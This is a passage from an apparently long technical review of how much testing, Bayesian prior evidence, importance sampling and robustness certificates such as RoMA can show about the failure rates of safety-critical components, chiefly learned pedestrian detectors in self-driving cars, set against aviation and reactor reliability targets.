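Oboril and colleagues made a similar calculation for missed vehicles, using recordings of motorway traffic. Cars spent about 20% of the time in positions where missing the vehicle ahead could cause a collision. A target of one collision per million hours therefore allows five dangerous misses per million hours. They then ran a published laser-scanner detector on 1.4 hours of recordings from another dataset and found three dangerous misses, spanning 17 images. Counting every image as a separate failure, they calculated one collision every 0.4 hours.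 This was an academic detector working alone, and they expect production systems with several kinds of sensor to do far better. They acknowledge that their count treats one long miss and many brief ones as equally dangerous.

A component's share of the allowed failure rate also depends on the safeguards around it. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) sketch an aircraft that lands using a camera. They allow 10⁻⁹ failures per approach for the function that reports the aircraft's pitch angle, but 10⁻⁴ for the learned runway detector, because conventional systems limit and monitor the detector's output. These figures are notional, and 10⁻⁴ is ten times the rate FAA guidance allows for a failure of that severity. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022)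 gives an example limit of 0.002 that counts only failures the component gives no warning of. A component that flags doubtful cases can therefore meet the limit with a higher raw error rate.

### Safer than whom?

All these allowances shrink or grow with the vehicle-level target, so it matters who chooses that target. In aviation, the regulator publishes the figure. In the BMW framework, the target is part of the product definition, which Werling and colleagues describe as an agreement between the product managers and the developers.

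Car makers commonly choose a comparative target called positive risk balance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines it as a lower risk of injury and death than with a state-of-the-art car driven by a human. Oboril and colleagues quote a German government ethics commission that considered licensing automated systems unjustifiable unless they promise less harm than human driving. The target is attractive because human drivers will continue to have fatal crashes while a safer system awaits approval.

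An absolute target is a fixed number that doesn't depend on how safely humans drive. It differs less from a relative target than it seems to, because aviation's 10⁻⁹ began as a comparison. Officials took the accident rate of existing aircraft and reasoned that new designs should do no worse. The FAA has kept the figures because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable. "Absolute" can also mean tolerating no risk at all, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) warns that rules based on this idea could keep automated vehicles off the road entirely.

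The weakness of a comparative target is that it depends on which human drivers the system is compared with. The average across all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones. A sober driver in a new car with automatic emergency braking is much harder to beat. The target also depends on the setting. Werling and colleagues note that restricting a system to easier conditions can make its target stricter, because people also crash less in those conditions. They require the system to beat human drivers by a safety margin at each level of injury. A car could still meet this requirement by protecting its passengers better while hitting more cyclists.

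Matching human drivers would probably not satisfy the public. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) reviews research in which most people rated their own driving as above average and wanted automated cars to be substantially safer than human drivers. Pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Such surveys can't settle what risk is acceptable, but they are a reason not to let buyers, let alone sellers, make that choice alone.

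For a car, a comparative target with a margin seems better than an absolute one, provided that the regulator fixes the baseline and the margin before testing starts. A developer who chooses them after seeing the results can pick ones that the car already meets. For a reactor's shutdown system, there may be no human fast enough to serve as a baseline, so the regulator has to set an absolute number.

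## How much can testing alone prove?

The most direct way to check whether a component meets a regulator's reliability target is to run it many times and count the failures. Testers don't need the weights for this, and the arithmetic is the same for a neural network as for a light bulb. This method works well for modest targets, but the strictest ones require more testing than anyone could finish.

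### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a component fails each test with probability p, and no test affects another. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of passes is unlikely. The assessor therefore picks a small probability α, usually 0.05, and rejects every value of p that would have made the observed run that unlikely:

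(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the number of tests needed is

n ≈ 3/p

Engineers can then claim with 95% confidence that the component's failure probability is below p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A target of 10⁻³ failures per demand requires 2,995 tests without a failure, and 10⁻⁴ requires 29,956. For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours, so aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years.

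In the earlier example, the pedestrian detector was allowed to miss at most 1 in 2,000 of the people who step into the road. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 6,000 encounters without a miss. At one encounter every 5,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of driving. Engineers can skip the uneventful hours by staging encounters on a track or replaying recordings, but they still need those hours to test for needless braking, which can happen at any time.

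The 95% figure means that a component that fails exactly as often as the limit allows has a 5% chance of passing. The test can also reject good components. One that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A developer therefore needs a component far better than the limit requires to be fairly sure of passing.

If the component fails once, the calculation has to include both results that would count as this good, no failures and one failure:

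(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

If one failure is allowed, showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per test is below p takes about 4.74/p tests, or roughly 4,740 for a target of 10⁻³. Allowing two failures raises this to about 6.3/p. The assessor has to decide how many failures to allow before testing starts. Suppose a tester plans 3,000 tests, extends the run to 4,740 only after seeing one failure, and passes the component if it doesn't fail again. A component exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

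The larger figures also assume that nobody repairs the component after it fails. There is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free tests since the repair.

### A target of one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered an aviation-style target of a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a 10-hour mission, which is one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. A system that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

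A single failure is poor evidence. If assessors judge a system by the time to its first failure and want to reject no more than 5% of good systems, they have a better than even chance of accepting a system that fails ten times as often. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies under test.

Testing is much more promising for systems that are seldom called on. Butler and Finelli kept the same target and assumed that a computer could run each test in a tenth of a second. The expected testing time before a first failure fell to 16 days for a system called once a month. It was 1.32 years for a system called daily and about 32 years for one called hourly.

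A system that is called on less often is easier to test against a given failure target, because it can fail a larger share of its calls and still meet the target over time, and because testers can skip the idle time between calls. A flight control system that takes in ten readings a second has no idle time to skip. Butler and Finelli caution that slower systems usually need more than a tenth of a second per input, and that someone also has to check each answer.

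Testing a reactor's shutdown system to a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies, or three weeks at one minute each. Littlewood reports that British engineers have run a test of about this size on reactor software.

Extrapolating from debugging records is unlikely to save much testing time, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest cause failures only rarely. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its first six bugs were removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing lengthened the expected time to the next failure less than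 fourfold. Extrapolation looks even less reliable for a learned component, because retraining it to correct one error can break behaviour that was correct.

### Even odds

An operator may care less about a limit on the failure rate than about how long the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answered this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior knowledge, who in effect treats every failure rate as equally likely, they found that after t₀ hours without failure

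chance of surviving a further t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of lasting that long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 1 in 2 chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 1 in 10 chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

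An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence can claim more than testing alone would support, but those reasons then provide most of the support for the claim. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The observer must have nearly all of that confidence before the test begins. Statisticians have since developed conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious way of including such prior beliefs.

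### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, its developers need

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. The same formula gives far smaller numbers for more common events:

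| Event (US rate per 100 million miles) | Failure-free miles, 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 64 million | 275 million | 422 million |
| Reported injuries (77) | 0.9 million | 3.9 million | 6.0 million |
| Reported crashes (190) | 0.4 million | 1.6 million | 2.4 million |

Kalra and Paddock include the 50% level because the car industry sometimes uses it for components. They stress that these figures are minimums, since real cars will crash. If the cars' death rate were near that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

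Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now covered almost the distance in the headline figure. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. However, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. This death counts even if Waymo's car did nothing wrong, because the human death rate also includes deaths regardless of blame. If it was the only death, the one-failure formula requires about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

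The results for ordinary crashes are much clearer. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 25%, so chance alone can't explain the gap. Deaths may not fall by the same proportion, because fatal crashes may have different causes from minor ones.

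### What the arithmetic assumes

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the conditions that must hold before these formulas are used. For learned perception, the hardest conditions to meet are having representative inputs and a reliable way to recognise wrong outputs.

Test inputs are representative if they occur as often in the tests as in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be exactly the same. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurs in the tests but occasionally occurs in a new installation, the software will stop doing its job there, even though the inputs are otherwise the same.

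Nobody can list every kind of scene a car's camera will encounter or say how often each occurs. Suppose a detector always misses people in falling snow, and snow accounts for 1 in 10,000 encounters where the engineers test it. The detector has a 74% chance of passing all of 3,000 tests and seeming to meet a limit of 1 miss in 1,000. If the car maker sells the car where snow accounts for 1 in 20 encounters, the detector will miss at least 5% of people, which is 50 times the limit. Waymo's record has a similar gap. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that it practically never snows in the cities covered, and that the comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways and can't adjust for the time of day.

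The tests also have to be independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next. Successive images of one pedestrian are not independent, so engineers should count encounters instead. But encounters can also share a cause of failure. If engineers film 6,000 encounters over 60 days and the weather decides the result for each day, they have only 60 independent trials. With no failures, those trials would support an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate.

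Memory inside the software causes another kind of dependence between test runs. Daniels and Tudor, who object to giving software a failure rate, imagine a program that passes 65,535 times and then fails on the next run because its counter overflows. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that testers should reset the program before each trial, and that the formulas never applied to a program that carries its counter from one run to the next. A network with fixed weights that processes each image independently meets this condition better than much conventional software. If other software tracks people across images, engineers have to treat the whole sequence between resets as a single input.

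The system and its surroundings also have to stay the same. Daniels and Tudor note that a claim covers only the software version tested, on the same hardware, and that testing must start over after a change unless engineers can justify keeping the earlier results. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) applies this to self-driving cars, where each update may invalidate earlier experience and updates may come weekly. Waymo's fleet added about 50 million miles in three months, or some 4 million a week. If it received a significant update every week, no version would come close to 275 million miles.

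Engineers can also overlook ways in which software depends on its surroundings. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developers had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Such dependencies are even harder to rule out in a learned component, because nobody chose which features of its input it relies on.

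Finally, testers have to notice every failure. This is fairly easy for a shutdown system, because engineers can calculate from temperatures and pressures whether it should have acted, but for a pedestrian detector somebody has to look at the images. If the checkers notice only half of the detector's misses, the engineers need twice as many tests to support the same claim. In practice they won't know the fraction, and a tired checker is likely to miss the same person in a dark raincoat that the detector missed. Checkers also report misses that didn't happen. If they do this in 1 encounter in 1,000, a run of 6,000 produces about six false failures to investigate.

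Faster computers make this condition more important. *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that inexpensive simulation now allows very long tests, so the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the method of judging outputs can be trusted. A simulator that draws pedestrians records where it placed them, so outputs can be checked against those positions, but engineers then have to show that its images are representative.

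### Counting hours already driven

A supplier may argue that customers have already done the testing. IEC 61508 allows this argument for existing software, under the name "proven in use". Annex D of part 7 lists how much failure-free history each safety integrity level (SIL) needs. For continuous operation at 95% confidence, the amount runs from 3 million hours at SIL 1 to 3 billion at SIL 4. These amounts correspond to the strict end of each level's failure-rate band. Ladkin and Littlewood's table uses the lenient end, so its amounts are a tenth as large.

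Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers simply look up the logged hours and declare their software good enough. They give the example of an operating system with 100 million logged hours and no failures. Everything it receives between startup and shutdown counts as one input, and that exact sequence will almost certainly never recur. They can't see how anyone could show that the new use has the same distribution of inputs as the old one. Yet Annex D describes its method as particularly appropriate for operating systems. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Ladkin (2015) takes this recommendation as a sign that the annex needs revising.

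Part 3 of the standard makes the problem worse by asking only that the new use be "sufficiently similar" to the old. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, shows the danger with a hypothetical temperature sensor. Its software has run for half a million hours without failing, in plants that shut down whenever conditions become extreme. The new plant reaches those extremes for a few hours every day. Newly substituted chips then raise several alarms at once, the software's log overflows, and the sensor fails about every two weeks, although its target allows only one failure in more than ten years. Ladkin (2013) reports in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* that the German national committee judged the standard's criteria inappropriate.

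A supplier of pedestrian detectors would also have trouble counting failures. When a detector misses someone and the driver brakes in time, usually nobody records the miss. Millions of hours of driving in customers' cars could therefore include thousands of misses without a single recorded failure.

### Should anyone quantify software at all?

Daniels and Tudor conclude from examples like the overflowing counter that the statistical model is fundamentally flawed for most software and creates false confidence. They would rely on careful requirements and mathematical proof, backed by testing. Their best evidence is that in nearly 30 years of aviation under DO-178B and DO-178C, investigators have attributed no loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements. That record excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software met its requirements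 but the requirements were unsafe.

Ladkin answers that Daniels and Tudor's examples break the model's conditions, so they show only that engineers must check those conditions before using the model. In the leap-year example, the date is an input to the program, and nobody should claim confidence about an input that the program has never received. Ladkin's example of a valid use is a reactor shutdown device that clears its memory after each command and works in surroundings that engineers have studied for decades.

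This is a good reply for a device with one input line, but it is less reassuring for software whose relevant inputs nobody can list, which is roughly Daniels and Tudor's concern. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ladkin agrees that nobody can just look up Annex D's numbers and apply them, and Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple safety interlock with no memory.

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that some practitioners they respect regard numerical claims as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Others had cited the pair's own work to defend certifying software without numbers. Littlewood and Strigini replied that even choosing between two sets of development practices depends on the probability of accidents under each. Aviation's safety record is itself a count of failures over time in service.

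The case for quantitative evidence is stronger for learned perception than for conventional software. Daniels and Tudor's alternative depends on precise requirements, which learned perception lacks, and aviation's safety record comes from code that people wrote to meet such requirements.

How much testing can prove depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini complain that other writers credit them with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, when they meant that the limit depends on the evidence and money available. A car maker could probably afford to test the pedestrian detector on 6,000 staged or recorded encounters, but would find it much harder to show that these resemble the encounters its customers will have.

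## Can other evidence or cleverer sampling reduce the testing needed?

Testing on 6,000 encounters uses no other evidence about the pedestrian detector. The assessor usually has some, such as how the supplier developed the detector or how similar ones have performed. The engineers can also simulate encounters, choosing them so that the detector misses pedestrians more often than it would on the road. Using the existing evidence or simulating encounters this way can substantially reduce the number of tests, but each adds an assumption that the tests can't check.

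### Starting from a partial belief

Bayesian statistics can combine earlier evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which states how probable every possible failure rate is. Few people hold beliefs that detailed, so they have to invent some of the details. After a run of tests without failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those inventions.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor supplies only two things: a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε, and a floor that the rate can't be below, say 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a tyre can always burst. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the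 safety claim and uses it to calculate the confidence in that claim.

Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is below p, which is a weaker claim than ε, and the system has passed n tests without failing. The worst prior then contains only two possibilities. With probability θ the system exactly meets the goal, and otherwise it is just barely too bad for the claim. A better good system or a worse bad one would make the clean record stronger evidence for the claim. The assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

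θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that a self-driving car is no deadlier than human drivers, for which RAND's figure was 275 million miles without a death. They set the goal at one-hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is no deadlier than human drivers, while an assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

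The formula is easier to follow as odds. For small failure rates, n clean tests multiply the odds in favour of the claim by e^(n(p − ε)). A confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% is 19 to 1, so the first assessor's tests only have to roughly double the odds. Someone who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, and someone who starts at 95% needs none. (The Bayesian 95% is the probability that the claim is true, which RAND's is not.)

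For the pedestrian detector, the limit was 1 miss in 2,000 encounters. If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the detector misses at most 1 in 20,000, about 1,660 encounters without a miss are enough, instead of 6,000. If the assessor is only 10% confident of this, the assessor needs about 11,400.

However many tests the system passes, this method never supports a claim stronger than the goal ε, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow the rate to be exactly ε. One death also raises the mileage the 90%-confident assessor needs from 69 million to about 1.56 billion, whereas the ordinary one-failure formula requires 435 million. The assessor has allowed that the car might be almost perfect, but an almost perfect car hardly ever kills anyone, so a death is much more likely if the car is a bad one.

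### What could justify 90%?

Zhao and colleagues get their high starting confidence largely from parts of the car that are not learned. A simple safety subsystem that stops the car can be verified conventionally. An assessor can then ask what fraction of earlier systems verified the same way turned out to be free of safety faults. Nobody has a comparable record for an encrypted pedestrian detector.

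Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, suggest that an assessor of a learned classifier might instead use evidence such as independent test results, robustness analyses, development records and experience with similar systems. Formal interview methods, which have been used in nuclear risk studies, help experts turn such evidence into a probability. These methods make the judgement easier to audit but don't ensure that it is correct. Salako and Muhammad also cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors, and use it to argue that error rates have a lower bound above zero.

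*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) still describes finding suitable priors for self-driving cars as an open problem. An assessor who has only the encrypted file and its interface description would struggle to defend a starting confidence much above one half, and at one half the method saves almost no testing. The assessor could use test results to raise that confidence, but could not then count the same tests in n.

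### Linked tests and vague records

The formula above also assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor have some doubt about independence. In one example, the assessor starts 75% confident that an emergency system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence in the claim first rises and then falls.

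A very long clean record is suspicious. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests. A worse system whose results are completely linked might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing every test and otherwise pass them all. It would have a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of a clean record, however long the testing went on. As a clean record grows, linked results eventually become the better explanation for it. In practice, the tests may have been too easy, or the test equipment may be failing to detect failures.

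If the software might be perfect, as a simple reactor shutdown program might be, confidence levels off instead of collapsing in this way. If an assessor is 70% confident that the program has no faults and gives linked results a 10% chance (an invented figure), confidence can approach 87.5% but never exceed it. This exception doesn't apply to a learned detector, which everyone expects to fail sometimes.

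An assessor may instead want to know how likely the system is to get through its next batch of work. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case answer to this question. Suppose the assessor of the pedestrian detector starts out 90% confident that it meets the goal of 1 in 20,000, then sees it pass 6,000 encounters. In the worst case, the detector has a 72% chance of passing the next 6,000. An observer with no prior knowledge would give it even odds. The worst-case prior for this question differs from the one for a claim about the failure rate, so an assessor who reuses one for the other can get an optimistic answer while believing it to be cautious.

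Poor records can cause the same kind of mistake. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. Its log might record that a failure occurred but not which kind. This makes no difference if there were no failures. After one failure, an assessor who ignores the distinction concludes that further failure-free operation will restore the lost confidence. But an assessor who knows the type of failure, and has set a floor only for the total failure rate, can find that no amount of failure-free operation will restore it.

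This happens because the assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor may never make that kind of error. In the worst case, a single such error then proves that the monitor is not good. Setting a separate floor for each kind of error makes recovery possible, but it can still take a thousand times as many clean decisions as the vaguer calculation gives. For a vague log, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible mix of failure types and keeping the lowest confidence.

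For a car, engineers may be unable to tell the type of failure even from a detailed log. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may or may not have been necessary. To find out, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, using a model of how the other road users would have behaved.

### Making failures common in a simulator

A simulator can easily run a million encounters, but estimating the rate of a rare failure can take all of them. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, this means about a million runs, which would produce about 100 misses.

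Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) sets out the correction, which weights each result by its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 happens in fog, and the detector misses 1 person in 10 in fog and no one otherwise, so its overall miss rate is 1 in 10,000. The engineers make half of the simulated encounters foggy and therefore give each foggy result a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 are foggy, and about 100 of those are misses. The weighted total of misses is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, and dividing by 2,000 runs gives 1 in 10,000. This estimate is about as precise as one from a million ordinary runs.

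Now suppose the detector has a second weakness that nobody suspected. In clear weather, 1 encounter in 1,000 has the sun low behind the pedestrian, and the detector misses 1 in 5 of these people. The true miss rate is now 3 in 10,000. But the 2,000 simulated runs include only about one low-sun encounter, and there is an 82% chance that they include no low-sun misses. The engineers would then report 1 in 10,000 with a narrow margin of error, when the true rate is three times as high. If the runs did include one low-sun miss, it would have a weight of about 2 instead of 0.002 and would multiply the estimate by 11.

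*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. Arief and Bai (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that with opaque systems it can cause dangerous underestimates that the usual diagnostic checks don't reveal. They train a second network to learn where the failures lie, and sensibly settle for estimating a bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself.

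Adaptive methods can search for the dangerous conditions, so engineers don't have to guess them. These methods start with a broad sample, simulate more runs like those that came closest to failure, and repeat. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate results in numerical examples with failure probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵. A pedestrian detector's limit of 1 in 2,000 falls within that range, though camera images are much messier than the formulas in such examples.

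The weights also depend on the operational profile. If fog is five times as common as the engineers assumed, the part of the miss rate that comes from fog is five times as high as estimated, and running more simulations will not correct the error.

### Finding failures is different from counting them

Many tools search a simulator for failures without estimating how often they happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks. If a search finds 40 failures overnight by steering towards them, 40 divided by the number of runs is not an estimate of the failure rate. The 40 may also be nearly identical. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024)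 notes that such searches tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe.

Fixing many failures also doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could repair dozens of these faults and still leave one that causes a failure every week.

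Engineers can estimate an overall failure rate from tests organised by scenario if they weight each scenario's miss rate by its share of real encounters. Within each scenario, they have to choose cases at random in realistic proportions or correct for not doing so.

Zhao and colleagues also show that scenario testing isn't always better at finding faults. If engineers spread 1,000 tests evenly over 100 scenarios, each scenario gets ten. A fault that appears only in fog then has ten chances to show up, compared with about one if the engineers sample encounters at random and 1 in 1,000 involves fog. But a fault in ordinary city traffic also has only ten chances, compared with about 500 under random sampling if half of all encounters are in such traffic.

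### How far to trust the simulator

Every figure from a simulator describes the simulated world. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between a simulated estimate and a real one to chance variation in both estimates and bias in the simulator. More data reduces the chance variation, but the bias remains until the simulator is improved.

In the worked example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios on the road, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The engineers want 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points. They get only 83%, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%. After they improve the simulator, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and just meets the 95% requirement. They then run it 50,000 times and obtain a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for its near-miss rate.

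That narrow interval shows how precisely the engineers know the simulator's near-miss rate, and the 3.4% measured on the road lies outside it. They can still relate the simulator's rate to the road only through the 2-point tolerance, which is based on 500 real scenarios.

The tolerance is smaller than the near-miss rate but far too loose for rare failures. The pedestrian detector's limit is 0.05%, so a 2-percentage-point tolerance is 40 times the limit. At a miss rate of 0.05%, 500 real encounters would probably include no misses, and a simulator that never produced a miss would appear to match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues accept this and conclude that trust in the simulator must also come from the quality of its physical models and development, which gives the assessor another prior belief to defend.

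### Certificates from small disturbances

Levy and Perl propose a certificate for opaque models that needs no simulator of the outside world. A public authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the model must tolerate. The developer then uses two sampling tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the model stays within the limit. Fixing the limit first is sensible, but the sampling stage is problematic.

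*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) introduced the first tool. It starts with one image that the network classifies correctly and makes perhaps 1,000 copies, each with small random changes to the pixels. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong label. A copy counts as a failure only if that score exceeds a threshold such as 60%, on the reasoning that a system can warn its operator when its confidence is low.

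If failures are very rare, 1,000 copies may contain none. RoMA therefore checks whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if they do, calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the threshold. In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the scores average 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4% of disturbed copies should fail.

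Fewer than 13% of 10,000 test photographs produced scores that followed a bell curve. For the rest, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or squeezes the scale of the scores to make them closer to normal, and tests them again. If they fail the second test, it reports no result. It completed 82% of the runs in one experiment and about 90% in another. The estimated failure probability was 0.6% for trucks and 2.9% for cats, and a regulator could use such differences to set stricter limits for the objects that matter most.

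gRoMA extends this from single images to a whole category, such as pedestrians. It draws a random sample of images from the category, runs RoMA on those that the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule about how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to stray from the true value, to set a margin of error.

### Can such a certificate reach one in a billion?

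Levy and Perl take aviation's 10⁻⁹ as the limit in their main example and point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required sample size in advance. For a margin of t and 99% confidence, it is

n = ln 100 / (2t²)

With t = 10⁻⁹, this comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. The zero-failure bound needs about 4.6 × 10⁹ for the same limit and confidence. At a million images a second, the first would take 73,000 years and the second 77 minutes. Hoeffding's inequality needs so many images because it allows for results that vary as widely as possible and doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. With a more realistic 10,000 images, its margin is about 1.5 percentage points. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, but here it requires about 500 million times as many images as the zero-failure bound.

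Fitting a bell curve to 1,000 scores can't replace further testing, because the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 1,000 scores usually lies a little over three above it. Suppose 1 disturbance in 100,000 makes the network miss the pedestrian completely. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such case, so the scores can pass the normality test and yield an estimate of 10⁻⁹ when the true figure is at least 10⁻⁵. Levy and Perl concede that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness like this and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

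Their evidence of accuracy is much coarser. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) compared RoMA with an exact method on networks small enough for the exact method to finish, and found that the two methods agreed to within 1%. That is good for a quick estimate, but a 1% error is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

For a pedestrian detector, the choice of images matters even more than the calculation. *gRoMA* (2023) scores only images that the network gets right, so its certificate, like a proof of local robustness, doesn't show how often the detector misses people.

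Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic emergency brake. They divide the allowed risk among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The example is a proof of concept and contains no measurements from a real detector. They also set the limit per hour of operation but compare it with a probability per disturbed image, which is a very different requirement at ten images a second.

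Levy and Perl offer two fallbacks for scores that don't fit a bell curve. The developer can narrow the range of disturbances until the scores do fit and declare the rest uncertified, or count every possible disturbance exactly, which quickly becomes impossible for large networks. Narrowing the range is honest if the certificate lists what it excludes, but a brake still has to work in the excluded conditions.

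With little computation, RoMA can compare two versions of a detector or find the categories that small disturbances affect most, but it shouldn't be the basis for a claim near 10⁻⁹.

### Guarantees without a bell curve

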